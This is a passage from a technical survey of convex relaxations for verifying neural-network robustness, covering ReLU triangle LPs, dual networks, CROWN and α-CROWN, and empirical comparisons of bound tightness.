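With the LP bounds, for example, the second triangle gives ReLU(f − x₃) ≤ 0.6(f − x₃ + 1). The output is then at most 0.4x₃ + 0.6f + 0.6, which reaches 1.9 when x₃ = 1 and f = 1.5. The error in f enters the calculation twice, because f itself can be too large and its upper bound also raises the second triangle. Replacing the triangles with boxes loosens the output bound the most here, while switching from interval to LP pre-activation bounds tightens it by only 0.1.

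In larger networks, a loose bound can also make a stable neuron look unstable. If a pre-activation actually ranges from 0.1 to 1 but the verifier's bounds are −0.5 and 1.2, the LP uses a triangle where a linear equation would have been exact. Salman and colleagues list this build-up of errors across layers as one cause of loose bounds, and they expect it to matter most in very deep or recurrent networks.

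### Sigmoid, tanh and other curves

The same idea works for smooth activation functions. For any function σ of one variable on an interval [l, u], the smallest convex set containing the graph lies between two *envelopes*. The lower envelope is the greatest convex function that never exceeds σ, and the upper envelope is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. For an unstable ReLU, the lower envelope is the ReLU itself and the upper envelope is the upper side of the triangle.

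The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are S-shaped, curving upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. If the whole interval lies to the right of zero, the upper envelope is the curve and the lower envelope is the chord between its endpoints. If the whole interval lies to the left, the upper envelope is the chord and the lower envelope is the curve.

If the interval contains zero, the upper envelope usually follows a straight line from the left endpoint to the point where the line is tangent to the curve, then follows the curve. For tanh between −1 and 1, the tangent point is at about x = 0.46. If the tangent point would lie beyond u, the envelope is the chord. The lower envelope is constructed the same way from the right endpoint.

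These sets have curved edges, so the relaxed problem is still convex but no longer an LP. To get an LP, a verifier can replace each curved edge with a few tangents, which loosens the relaxation slightly. The step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, doesn't need this approximation because its convex hull is a quadrilateral with corners (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, 1) and (0, 1).

### Optimisable relaxations for general activation functions

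Many fast verifiers use an even simpler relaxation, with one straight line below each activation function and one above it. This lets them pass linear bounds from layer to layer without an LP solver. The pair of lines that encloses the least area at each neuron does not always give the best bound on the output, so tools such as α-CROWN adjust the lines by gradient descent to improve that bound. This requires a family of lines that remain valid throughout the adjustment, and experts have had to derive such families by hand for each activation function.

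Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, describe a general method called SLiR. It chooses the slope m of the upper line freely and then computes the smallest offset that makes the line valid:

b(m) = max { f(x) − mx : x between l and u }

For any slope m, the line mx + b(m) is at or above f everywhere on the interval. For the lower line, SLiR takes the minimum instead of the maximum. Gradient descent can therefore change the slopes without making the bounds unsound.

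For some functions the offset has an exact formula. The maximum of f(x) − mx occurs either at an endpoint or where the derivative of f equals m. The derivative equals m where σ(x) = ½ ± √(¼ − m) for the sigmoid, and where tanh(x) = ±√(1 − m) for tanh. For tanh between −1 and 1 with slope 0.5, the candidates are the endpoints and x ≈ ±0.88, and the largest value of tanh(x) − 0.5x among them is about 0.266. The upper line is therefore 0.5x + 0.266, with the offset rounded up slightly in practice.

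Other functions have no such formula, including GELU, which Kern and colleagues note is used in GPT and BERT. For these, SLiR first encloses the function between two piecewise linear functions. This requires only a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how steep the function can be. If f is 2 at some point and its steepness never exceeds 3, then f is at most 2.3 at a distance of 0.1 from that point. By sampling more points where the resulting bounds are loosest, SLiR can bound the function as closely as required. This is slow, but SLiR does it only once, before gradient descent begins. After that, finding an offset only requires checking the ends of the linear pieces.

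When optimising the slopes, the method considers only those that occur in the function's envelope, since any steeper or flatter line can be replaced by a better one. It also expresses each slope through a sigmoid, so that gradient descent can't leave the permitted range. When Kern and colleagues removed either step, the method proved fewer properties on several networks.

They tested SLiR on image classifiers with six activation functions. The results below are for networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 100 images per network and brightness changes of up to 8/255. The second column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that any verifier could prove robust.

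| Activation function | No counterexample found | α-CROWN | SLiR, initial lines | SLiR, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| AtanSq | 88 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| LogLog | 85 | numerical error | 23 | 32 |

SLiR improves most on α-CROWN for functions that α-CROWN has to break into simpler operations. Mish, for instance, is x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), and relaxing each operation separately adds an error at every step. For GELU, where α-CROWN has its own hand-made relaxation, SLiR proves only five more images robust. Most of SLiR's advantage is present before any optimisation, so it comes more from better starting lines than from the adjustable slopes. SOL, an older method that computes fixed lines, proved 73 images robust for GELU and 76 for Swish, almost as many as the optimised SLiR.

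On separate sigmoid and tanh networks, where good relaxations already existed, α-CROWN and the exact version of SLiR performed nearly equally. Both proved 33 images robust for sigmoid, and for tanh SLiR proved 21 and α-CROWN 20, but SLiR took about 40 to 60 per cent longer. On networks for colour photographs, SLiR proved at most 28 of 100 images robust, and none with LiSHT, even though the allowed changes were only 1/255. SLiR's main practical benefit is therefore that it supports more activation functions with less programming work. For the functions that both tools support, SLiR needs 154 lines of code and α-CROWN needs 1,340.

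### Max-pooling, softmax and attention

Some operations combine several inputs, so a relaxation has to cover a graph in more than two dimensions. *Max-pooling*, common in image networks, outputs the largest of a group of numbers c₁, …, c_k. If each cᵢ has a lower bound lᵢ, Ehlers constrains the output d by

d ≥ cᵢ, for every i  
d ≤ c₁ + … + c_k − (l₁ + … + l_k) + max(l₁, …, l_k)

The upper limit is valid because each number that is not the largest adds at least its lower bound to the sum. Salman and colleagues point out that these are not the tightest possible linear constraints, although Ehlers says they are. For two numbers between 0 and 1, the upper limit is c₁ + c₂, which allows an output of 2 when both are 1. The true upper envelope is the smaller of c₁ + c₂ and 1.

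This envelope gives the exact upper bound of 1 for the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives 1.5 when the same function is written with ReLUs. A convex relaxation thus depends partly on how the network expresses a function, and rewriting max-pooling as ReLUs can loosen the bounds.

*Softmax* turns a list of scores s₁, …, s_k into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of item i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. With two scores, the first weight is the sigmoid of s₁ − s₂, so the sigmoid's envelopes are enough. With more scores, a verifier can break the calculation into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so each has a chord as its upper envelope and the curve itself as its lower one.

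The product is harder because it is neither convex nor concave. Suppose x lies between l and u, and y between l′ and u′. Then (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0, since neither factor is negative, and expanding this gives a linear lower limit on the product:

xy ≥ l′x + ly − ll′

The other three combinations of limits give three more inequalities. The four together, known as the McCormick inequalities, describe the convex hull of the product's graph. Even this hull can be very loose. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the hull includes every value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0.

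*Attention*, the central operation of transformer networks, needs such products both before and after the softmax. Each score is computed by multiplying the corresponding entries of two lists that depend on the input and adding the results. The softmax turns the scores into weights, which then multiply a third list that also depends on the input. A verifier that relaxes each product separately accumulates their errors. It also loses the constraint that the weights sum to 1, though it can restore this with one linear equation. SLiR does not solve the problem because it handles only functions of a single input.

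## Computing valid bounds without a full solver

The triangle relaxation turns each bound into a linear programme (LP), but a large network needs too many of them. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 LPs per image. At ten seconds per LP, ten images would take about 11 days without parallel computing. LPs for deeper layers also take longer to solve, because each one includes all the layers before it. Wong and Kolter considered even the final LPs, one for each image and wrong class, impractical to solve with standard methods.

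Most fast verifiers therefore compute a valid bound without solving these LPs, using calculations similar to running the network backwards. The bound may be somewhat looser than the LP's optimum.

### Bounds from multipliers

An earlier example LP maximised x₁ + x₂ with both variables between 0 and 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ at most 2. Multiplying the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 by ½ each and adding them gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, so no feasible point has a value above 1.5. Other multipliers give other bounds. For instance, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, which is true but looser.

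The *dual problem* is to find the multipliers that give the best bound. Any multipliers that satisfy its constraints form a feasible dual point, and by *weak duality* every such point gives a valid bound on the optimum of the original, or *primal*, problem. Under *strong duality*, which holds for every LP that has an optimum, the best of these bounds equals the primal optimum.

Weak duality lets a solver stop early and still give a valid bound. Suppose a solver working on the primal problem stops at (1, 0.4), where the objective is 1.4. This shows that the maximum is at least 1.4, but a verifier needs an upper bound. A solver working on the dual has an upper bound at every step. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) calls methods with this property "anytime" and notes that most standard LP relaxations give a valid bound only when the solver reaches the optimum.

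The multipliers also serve as a certificate. Someone else can check the bound by multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results, without trusting the program that found the multipliers.

### The dual network

Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through the network produces a feasible dual point for the triangle LP. They state the problem as minimising c·y over the relaxation. Setting c = −a and negating the result gives an upper bound on a·y.

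Give each layer's linear equation a vector of multipliers νₖ and add the products to the objective:

c·ẑₙ + the sum over all layers of νₖ·(ẑₖ − Wₖzₖ₋₁ − bₖ)

The added terms are zero at every feasible point, so the objective is unchanged there. Now choose νₙ = −c, which cancels the output term, and write ν̂ₖ for Wₖ₊₁ᵀνₖ₊₁, the next layer's multipliers carried back through its weights. Regrouping the rest gives

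−(ν₁·b₁ + … + νₙ·bₙ) − ν̂₀·x + the sum over all hidden neurons of (νẑ − ν̂z)

Each variable part involves either the input or a single neuron. Minimising the parts separately therefore gives a lower bound on the whole expression. It remains to choose ν for each neuron:

- **Active neurons** have z = ẑ, so the neuron's part is (ν − ν̂)ẑ. Choosing ν = ν̂ makes it zero.
- **Inactive neurons** have z = 0, so the part is νẑ. Choosing ν = 0 makes it zero.
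- **Unstable neurons** have (ẑ, z) inside the triangle, and a linear function on a triangle takes its minimum at a corner. At the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the part equals νl, 0 and (ν − ν̂)u.

For an unstable neuron, the best ν depends on the sign of ν̂. If ν̂ is positive, raising ν lowers the value at the first corner and raises it at the third, so the minimum is highest when the two are equal, at ν = ν̂u/(u − l). The neuron then contributes lν, a negative number that loosens the bound. If ν̂ is negative, ν = αν̂ works for any α between 0 and 1. The values at the first and third corners are then zero or more, so the neuron contributes zero.

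The complete backward pass is:

νₙ = −c  
ν̂ₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀνₖ₊₁, for k = n − 1, …, 0  
ν = ν̂, for every active neuron  
ν = 0, for every inactive neuron  
ν = ν̂u/(u − l) if ν̂ ≥ 0, and αν̂ if ν̂ < 0, for every unstable neuron

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x̄, the bound is

−(ν₁·b₁ + … + νₙ·bₙ) − x̄·ν̂₀ − ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ + the sum of lν over unstable neurons with ν > 0

Here ‖ν̂₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of ν̂₀, so the second and third terms give the minimum of −ν̂₀·x over the ball. Wong and Kolter call these equations the *dual network* because they have the same layered form as the original network, with a kinked function at each unstable neuron.

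The best choice of every α gives the same value as the LP, as long as l and u don't exclude points that the earlier layers' constraints allow. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), the slope already used for positive ν̂, instead of searching for the best choice. This makes the whole backward pass linear. They can then bound all the neurons in a layer together by treating each as an output, which gives the pre-activation bounds for the next layer's triangles. This step takes the most computation because it needs one pass for every input coordinate and another for every unstable neuron. The calculation is also differentiable, so they can use the bound as a training objective.

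### The maximum network

The maximum network takes inputs from a region with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.5. Its first hidden neuron receives x₁ − x₂, which has bounds −1 and 1, so the neuron is unstable. The second receives x₂ and is active, so it outputs x₂ unchanged. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and all biases are zero.

For an upper bound on f, set c = −1:

1. The output's multiplier is 1. Carrying it back through the output weights gives (1, 1).
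2. The unstable neuron multiplies its value by u/(u − l) = ½, and the active neuron keeps its value. This gives (0.5, 1).
3. The first neuron's weights are (1, −1) and the second's are (0, 1). The value for x₁ is therefore 0.5, and the value for x₂ is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which gives (0.5, 0.5).

The centre contributes −(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = −0.5, the radius contributes −0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.5, and the unstable neuron contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The dual value is −0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −1.5, so −f is at least −1.5 and f is at most 1.5. This bound equals the LP's answer and took a few multiplications to compute.

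α did not appear because the value reaching the unstable neuron was positive. For the lower bound, c = 1 and the signs flip. The values become (−1, −1), (−α, −1) and (−α, α − 1), and the dual value is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for every α between 0 and 1. The two passes together prove that the output lies in [0, 1.5].

### A dual of the exact network

The multipliers above apply to the relaxed network. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) instead start from the exact network in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. They give each linear and activation equation a multiplier, multiply it by the difference between the equation's two sides, and add the products to the objective. This is the *Lagrangian* method for replacing constraints with terms in the objective.

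The resulting problem again splits into smaller problems, one for each neuron. For a neuron with activation function σ, the problem is to minimise νẑ − ν̂σ(ẑ) for ẑ between l and u. This problem has one variable, and there is an exact formula for its minimum when σ is ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. The multipliers on neighbouring layers no longer have to match. Any mismatch adds a term, which the method bounds using the range of each neuron's output.

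Every choice of multipliers therefore gives a valid bound, and finding the best choice is an unconstrained convex problem. Dvijotham and colleagues solve it with a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent that handles functions with kinks. They point out that Wong and Kolter's backward pass makes the search non-convex, because the bound multiplies the α values of different layers. A search over α could get stuck at a local optimum, although its bound would still be valid.

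The method also allows input regions that aren't convex, as long as a computer can quickly maximise a linear function over them. One example is the set of images that differ from the original in at most k pixels, each by at most ε. Changing the k pixels with the largest weights maximises a linear function over this set.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, the best bound from the exact equations equals the bound from Ehlers's LP, which uses the triangles. The expression νẑ − ν̂z is linear in ẑ and z, so its minimum over the graph of the ReLU equals its minimum over the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle. In the maximum network, the unstable neuron has ν = ½ and ν̂ = 1. The exact expression ½ẑ − max(0, ẑ) reaches its minimum of −½ at ẑ = −1 and ẑ = 1, so the neuron contributes −½, as before.

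Salman and colleagues extend this to other activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows. They prove that the Lagrangian dual of the exact problem has the same optimal value as the dual of the best layer-wise relaxation, which uses the convex hull of each activation function's graph. They also prove strong duality for the relaxation, so the primal relaxation has this value too.

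The usual proof of strong duality for convex problems needs a point strictly inside all the inequality constraints, and a network's relaxation may not have one. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation is always −1 but its computed bounds are −1 and 1. The only point left is the corner (−1, 0), where the upper and lower sides of the triangle meet. Salman and colleagues instead prove strong duality using the fact that the envelopes have limited slopes.

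Working on the dual can therefore save time, but it can't give a tighter bound than the best layer-wise relaxation. Different duals can approach that bound at different speeds. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, use a dual with a smaller set of multipliers to search, which always includes the best ones. They prove that any multipliers from Dvijotham and colleagues' method give a bound at least as tight when used in the new dual. Their program handles several hundred LPs at once on one graphics processor (GPU).

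### Linear bound propagation

*Linear bound propagation* derives the same bounds without duality. It substitutes the two straight lines that enclose each activation function into the network's formula, working from the output back to the input.

For an unstable ReLU, the two lines are

αẑ ≤ z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and no straight line gives a tighter upper limit anywhere between l and u. The lower line has to be chosen, because the triangle has two lower sides, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ, and a single line can't follow both.

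To bound an output from above, the verifier starts with the output's formula in terms of the last hidden layer. It replaces each z that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each z that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is linear in the pre-activations, which are linear in the layer before, so the verifier can repeat the step until only the input remains. It then computes the maximum over the input ball with the same formula that gives the exact bounds for the first hidden layer.

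In the maximum network, this gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, f ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½. The weights (½, ½) are the final values of the dual network's backward pass. Salman and colleagues show that, in general, bound propagation evaluates the dual at a particular feasible point, and that the lower slope is the α of the dual network.

Several independently developed methods differ mainly in this slope. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). This matches Wong and Kolter's fixed α, and the two methods give the same bounds. The paper reports that Fast-Lin is at least 100 times faster than LP-based methods, with bounds of similar quality.

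*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which allows the two slopes to differ and chooses the lower one, α, separately for each neuron. The usual aim is to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is ½αl² to the left of zero and ½(1 − α)u² to the right. The best slope is therefore 1 if u is larger than −l, and 0 if it is smaller. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, slope 1 leaves an area of 0.5, while Fast-Lin's slope of ¾ leaves 1.5.

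Zhang and colleagues use these bounds to find the largest ball around an image within which they can prove the network robust. CROWN's radii were up to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. It also handles the sigmoid, tanh and arctan activation functions.

DeepPoly comes from program analysis and uses the same lines for ReLUs. Salman and colleagues note that its bounds are numerically identical to CROWN's, although the implementations differ and DeepPoly's also accounts for rounding errors.

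### Optimising the slopes

The slope that gives the relaxation the smallest area doesn't always give the tightest bound on the output. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation a runs from −1 to 1, so that every slope gives the same area. The table shows the lower bounds that three slopes produce for three expressions whose true minimum is 0.

| Expression | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
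| ReLU(a) | 0 | −½ | −1 |
| ReLU(a) − ½a | −½ | 0 | −½ |
| ReLU(a) − a | −1 | −½ | 0 |

For the second expression, for example, ReLU(a) ≥ αa gives a lower bound of (α − ½)a, which is negative for some a unless α = ½. The best slope therefore depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. The triangle gives a lower bound of 0 in all three cases because an LP can use both of the triangle's lower sides.

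Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, find good slopes by gradient ascent. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, starts from an ordinary choice of slopes and computes the bound with a backward pass. It then calculates how the bound would change with each α and adjusts all the slopes to improve it:

lower bound = maximum over α of (minimum over x of L(x, α)), with every α between 0 and 1

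Bound propagation produces L(x, α), a linear function of the input x. Every α in its allowed range gives a valid bound, so the search over α can stop at any time. Each step of the search uses the same operations as training a network, which GPUs perform quickly and for many problems at once.

With the same pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give the same output bound as the LP. α-CROWN can sometimes give a tighter bound than a typical LP-based verifier because it also adjusts the pre-activation bounds. An LP-based verifier usually computes those bounds with a fast method and keeps them fixed while it solves the final LP.

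The maximum of three inputs shows how much the pre-activation bounds matter, even without adjusting any slopes. The triangle LP gave an upper bound of 2 with interval pre-activation bounds and 1.9 with LP ones. Bound propagation also gives 1.9, because it finds the same range for the second ReLU's input as the LP did. This simpler calculation therefore gives a tighter bound than an exact LP that uses interval pre-activation bounds. In general, solving an LP for every neuron gives bounds at least as tight as α-CROWN's, so α-CROWN is also subject to the limit in Salman and colleagues' theorem.

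Optimising each pre-activation bound separately would require a set of slopes for each bound. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that the original α-CROWN uses the same slopes for all of these bounds and for the output. This keeps the number of slopes proportional to the number of neurons, but a slope that tightens one bound may loosen another.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how they treat an unstable ReLU and in how much work each bound takes:

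| Method | Treatment of an unstable ReLU | Work for one bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | box | part of one forward pass |
| Fast-Lin; Wong and Kolter with fixed α | two parallel lines | one backward pass |
| CROWN and DeepPoly | two lines, lower slope usually 0 or 1 | one backward pass |
| α-CROWN | two lines, lower slope optimised | a backward pass and a gradient at every step |
| LP solver | full triangle | one complete LP |

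Bound propagation computes pre-activation bounds for every layer, and each backward pass runs back to the input. Its total running time therefore grows with the square of the depth, while that of interval arithmetic grows linearly. De Palma and colleagues note that the pre-activation bounds easily become the slowest part. A classifier with 10,000 hidden neurons and ten classes needs up to 20,000 pre-activation bounds for each image, but bounds on only nine margins. Verifiers therefore often use a fast method for the hidden neurons and a slower one for the output.

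An LP solver can still be worth the extra computation when faster bounds narrowly fail to prove a property. Salman and colleagues compared solving LPs for every neuron with Wong and Kolter's fixed-α method on networks that recognise handwritten digits. For an ordinarily trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and brightness changes of up to 0.02, the fixed-α method failed to prove 35.1 per cent of the test images robust. The LPs reduced this to 26.4 per cent. For a network trained to make such proofs easy, with changes of up to 0.1, the figures were 18.3 and 17.2 per cent, so the LPs added little. The comparison doesn't include α-CROWN, which came later and achieves some of this improvement with less computation.

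LPs can also detect contradictions. Complete verifiers often use *branch-and-bound*, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. A case might require both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ to be positive, which is impossible. An LP solver can find that the case has no solution, but ordinary bound propagation returns a bound as if the case could occur. Xu and colleagues use bound propagation by default and call an LP solver only when they need this check. Their verifier was about 30 times faster than a basic one that solved an LP for every case. *Beta-CROWN* later built the case conditions into bound propagation, so its verifier is complete without an LP solver.

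Current tools mostly follow this approach. α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with the method from *Beta-CROWN*, won the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. Ten of the 13 tools in that competition ran on a machine with a GPU. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

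General-purpose solvers are still useful for exact methods on smaller networks. α,β-CROWN encodes some of these networks as mixed-integer programmes for the commercial solver Gurobi, using pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN to make them easier to solve. Its developers already did this in 2021 and found it helpful on some benchmarks, even though the competition's GPU machine had weak CPUs. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), they explain that they don't use an LP solver to tighten bounds, because α-CROWN can produce tighter bounds than a typical LP verifier when it also optimises the pre-activation bounds.

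## Measuring how loose a bound is, and why

Suppose a verifier has to prove that a margin is always positive, and its lower bound is −0.3. Some input may have a negative margin, or the margin may be positive everywhere and the bound too loose to show it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) treats such a result as unknown until the verifier refines the bound or finds a counterexample. It helps to know how far the bound could be from the true minimum margin before using computation to refine it.

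### Bracketing the true value

An *attack* is a search for an input that violates the claim. The most common is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which starts from an input in the region, computes how the margin changes with each input coordinate, and takes a small step that lowers the margin. If the step leaves the region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside. It repeats these steps many times, often from several starting points. Anyone can check the result by running the network on the input PGD finds.

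Some input attains the smallest margin that the attack finds, so the true minimum can't be higher. The relaxation limits it from the other side:

relaxed lower bound ≤ true minimum ≤ smallest margin found

For a maximum, the order is reversed, so the relaxation gives an upper bound and an attack gives a lower bound. In the maximum network with inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and an attack easily finds the output 1, for example at (1, 0). The upper bound proves that the output never exceeds 1.6, and the attack refutes the claim that it never exceeds 0.9. It is also true that the output never exceeds 1.2, but the upper bound is too loose to prove this, and an output of 1 is consistent with the claim whether or not it is true.

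This bracket is 0.5 wide, which equals the relaxation gap here because the attack found the true maximum. An attack can also miss the maximum. Suppose the output is ReLU(x − 0.9), with x between 0 and 1. An attack that follows the slope from x = 0.5 stays there, because the slope is zero, and returns an output of 0, although the true maximum is 0.1. A wide bracket can therefore come from a loose relaxation, a weak attack or both.

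An exact solver can separate the two errors if the network is small enough. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) compared relaxed bounds with the exact mixed-integer (MILP) optimum on 100 small ReLU networks. The standard semidefinite relaxation, which constrains the products of neurons' values as well as the values themselves, left large gaps. A tighter semidefinite relaxation matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases. These results may not carry over to large networks, where errors can build up over more layers.

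For classifiers, researchers often report lower and upper limits on the *robust error*, the share of test images that the network mislabels, either as they are or after some allowed change. The lower limit is the share of images with a witness, and the upper limit is the share that the verifier can't prove robust. The upper limit depends only on whether each margin bound is above zero, so improving a bound from −10 to −0.1 doesn't change it.

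Another common measure is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. A verifier searches for the largest radius at which its proof succeeds, and an attack searches for the smallest radius at which it finds an adversarial example. The true distance lies between these two radii. This measure shows gradual improvements, but each image requires many runs of the verifier.

### The gap in 2019

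By 2019 there were many fast verifiers, but their brackets were wide. The fast methods solve the triangle LP only approximately, so solving it exactly might have closed most of the gap. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to test this on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They solved an LP for every neuron, which gives the best bound that any layer-wise relaxation of a ReLU network can reach. They compared this bound with the results of Wong and Kolter's fast dual method, PGD and a MILP solver with a one-hour time limit.

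The table gives some of their brackets for the robust error of digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Adversarial training trains the network on examples that an attack generates, and training against the relaxation uses the relaxed bound as the objective.

| Training | Radius | Attack: at least | MILP solver | Full LP: at most | Fast dual: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
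| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, attacks gave a lower bound of 15.86 per cent on the robust error. The fast dual gave an upper bound of 71.34 per cent, which the full LP lowered to 61.59 per cent. The extra computation therefore narrowed the gap between the bounds by less than a fifth.

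The MILP results explain much of the remaining 46 points. The solver proved that the error is at most 34.37 per cent, so on at least 27 per cent of the test images the network is robust but the LP failed to prove it. The solver also found vulnerable images that PGD had missed, but these raised the lower limit by only 0.4 points. It ran out of time on the other 18 per cent or so, and the network could be robust or vulnerable on those images.

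The network trained against the relaxation gave a very different result. The solver finished on every image and found a robust error of exactly 14.45 per cent at radius 0.1. The LP's upper bound of 17.24 per cent was 2.8 points too high, and the attack's lower bound was 1.1 points too low. The looseness of a relaxation thus depends heavily on the network as well as on the method. A network with a tight bound can still be inaccurate. At radius 0.3 the LP came within 0.4 points of the exact error, but that network mislabelled 39 per cent of the unperturbed images.

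The bounds were similarly loose when measured by distance to the nearest adversarial example. For digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, attacks succeeded at radii 1.5 to 5 times the largest proved radius. On photographs the factor was about 1.5 to 2. For one small convolutional network with ordinary training, the average proved radius was 0.015 with the fast dual and 0.019 with the full LP, while attacks needed 0.053. Untrained networks with random weights had factors of 2 to 3, so training isn't the only source of the gap.

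These distance results come from only ten images per dataset. The LP searches also stopped at a precision of 5 per cent of the fast method's radius, so small differences between the methods mean little, but the overall gap is much larger. Salman and colleagues called the limit a *convex relaxation barrier* because no method of this kind can get past it, even with a better solver.

### What later methods changed

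Later verifiers got past this barrier by using methods it doesn't apply to. Most now split the problem into cases, and many add constraints that link several neurons. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. They tested networks from earlier papers, including those of Salman and colleagues, but limited the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of a change instead of the largest change to any pixel, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2019 figures.

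The next table gives the share of images that each method proved robust. The attack column gives the share on which PGD found no counterexample, so no verifier could exceed it. β-CROWN adds case splitting to linear bound propagation. SDP-CROWN adds semidefinite constraints instead, and the affine-image version tracks how each layer's weights stretch and rotate the set of possible values.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Attack limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Affine-image version with splitting |
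|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| Photographs, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training, 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

On the adversarially trained digit network, α-CROWN verified none of the images. The strongest method came within two percentage points of the upper limit set by the attack, taking about seven seconds per image on average. Almost all of α-CROWN's failures were due to the relaxation, because the network is robust on at least 96.5 per cent of the images. On the photographs, the strongest method is still about 14 points below the attack's limit, and these results don't show how much of that gap is due to the verifier and how much to the attack.

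The ℓ2 setting is especially hard for α-CROWN because α-CROWN encloses each layer's possible pre-activations in a box. The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a layer of 100 neurons, that is a factor of 10.

### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues list three sources of error: the relaxation treats each neuron separately, it computes bounds from earlier bounds, and it loses some precision at every unstable neuron.

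#### Neurons treated separately

A small example from Mao and colleagues shows the first error in isolation. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. If two separate neurons compute the two terms and x runs from −1 to 1, each neuron gets its own triangle. At x = 0, each triangle allows any value from 0 to ½, so the relaxation permits outputs from −½ to ½. The two neurons always have the same output in the real network, but no constraint in the relaxation links their outputs.

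The maximum network loses precision in a similar way. For all inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1. The triangle can't contain this inequality because the triangle describes the ReLU using only the neuron's own pre-activation, x₁ − x₂, and the inequality also involves x₂, the pre-activation of the other hidden neuron.

If the verifier uses only the separate ranges, with x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, it has to allow for both being 1 at once, where the inequality would be false. No input produces that combination, since it would require x₁ = 2. Chiu and colleagues call this *geometric loss*, the error from replacing the true set of pre-activations with a larger, simpler one. They distinguish it from *functional loss*, which occurs when a method searches only some of the linear bounds valid on the simpler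 set. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss at a ReLU layer, because its best line is exactly tight over the box formed by the separate ranges, so all the error there comes from using the box.

#### Bounds computed from earlier bounds

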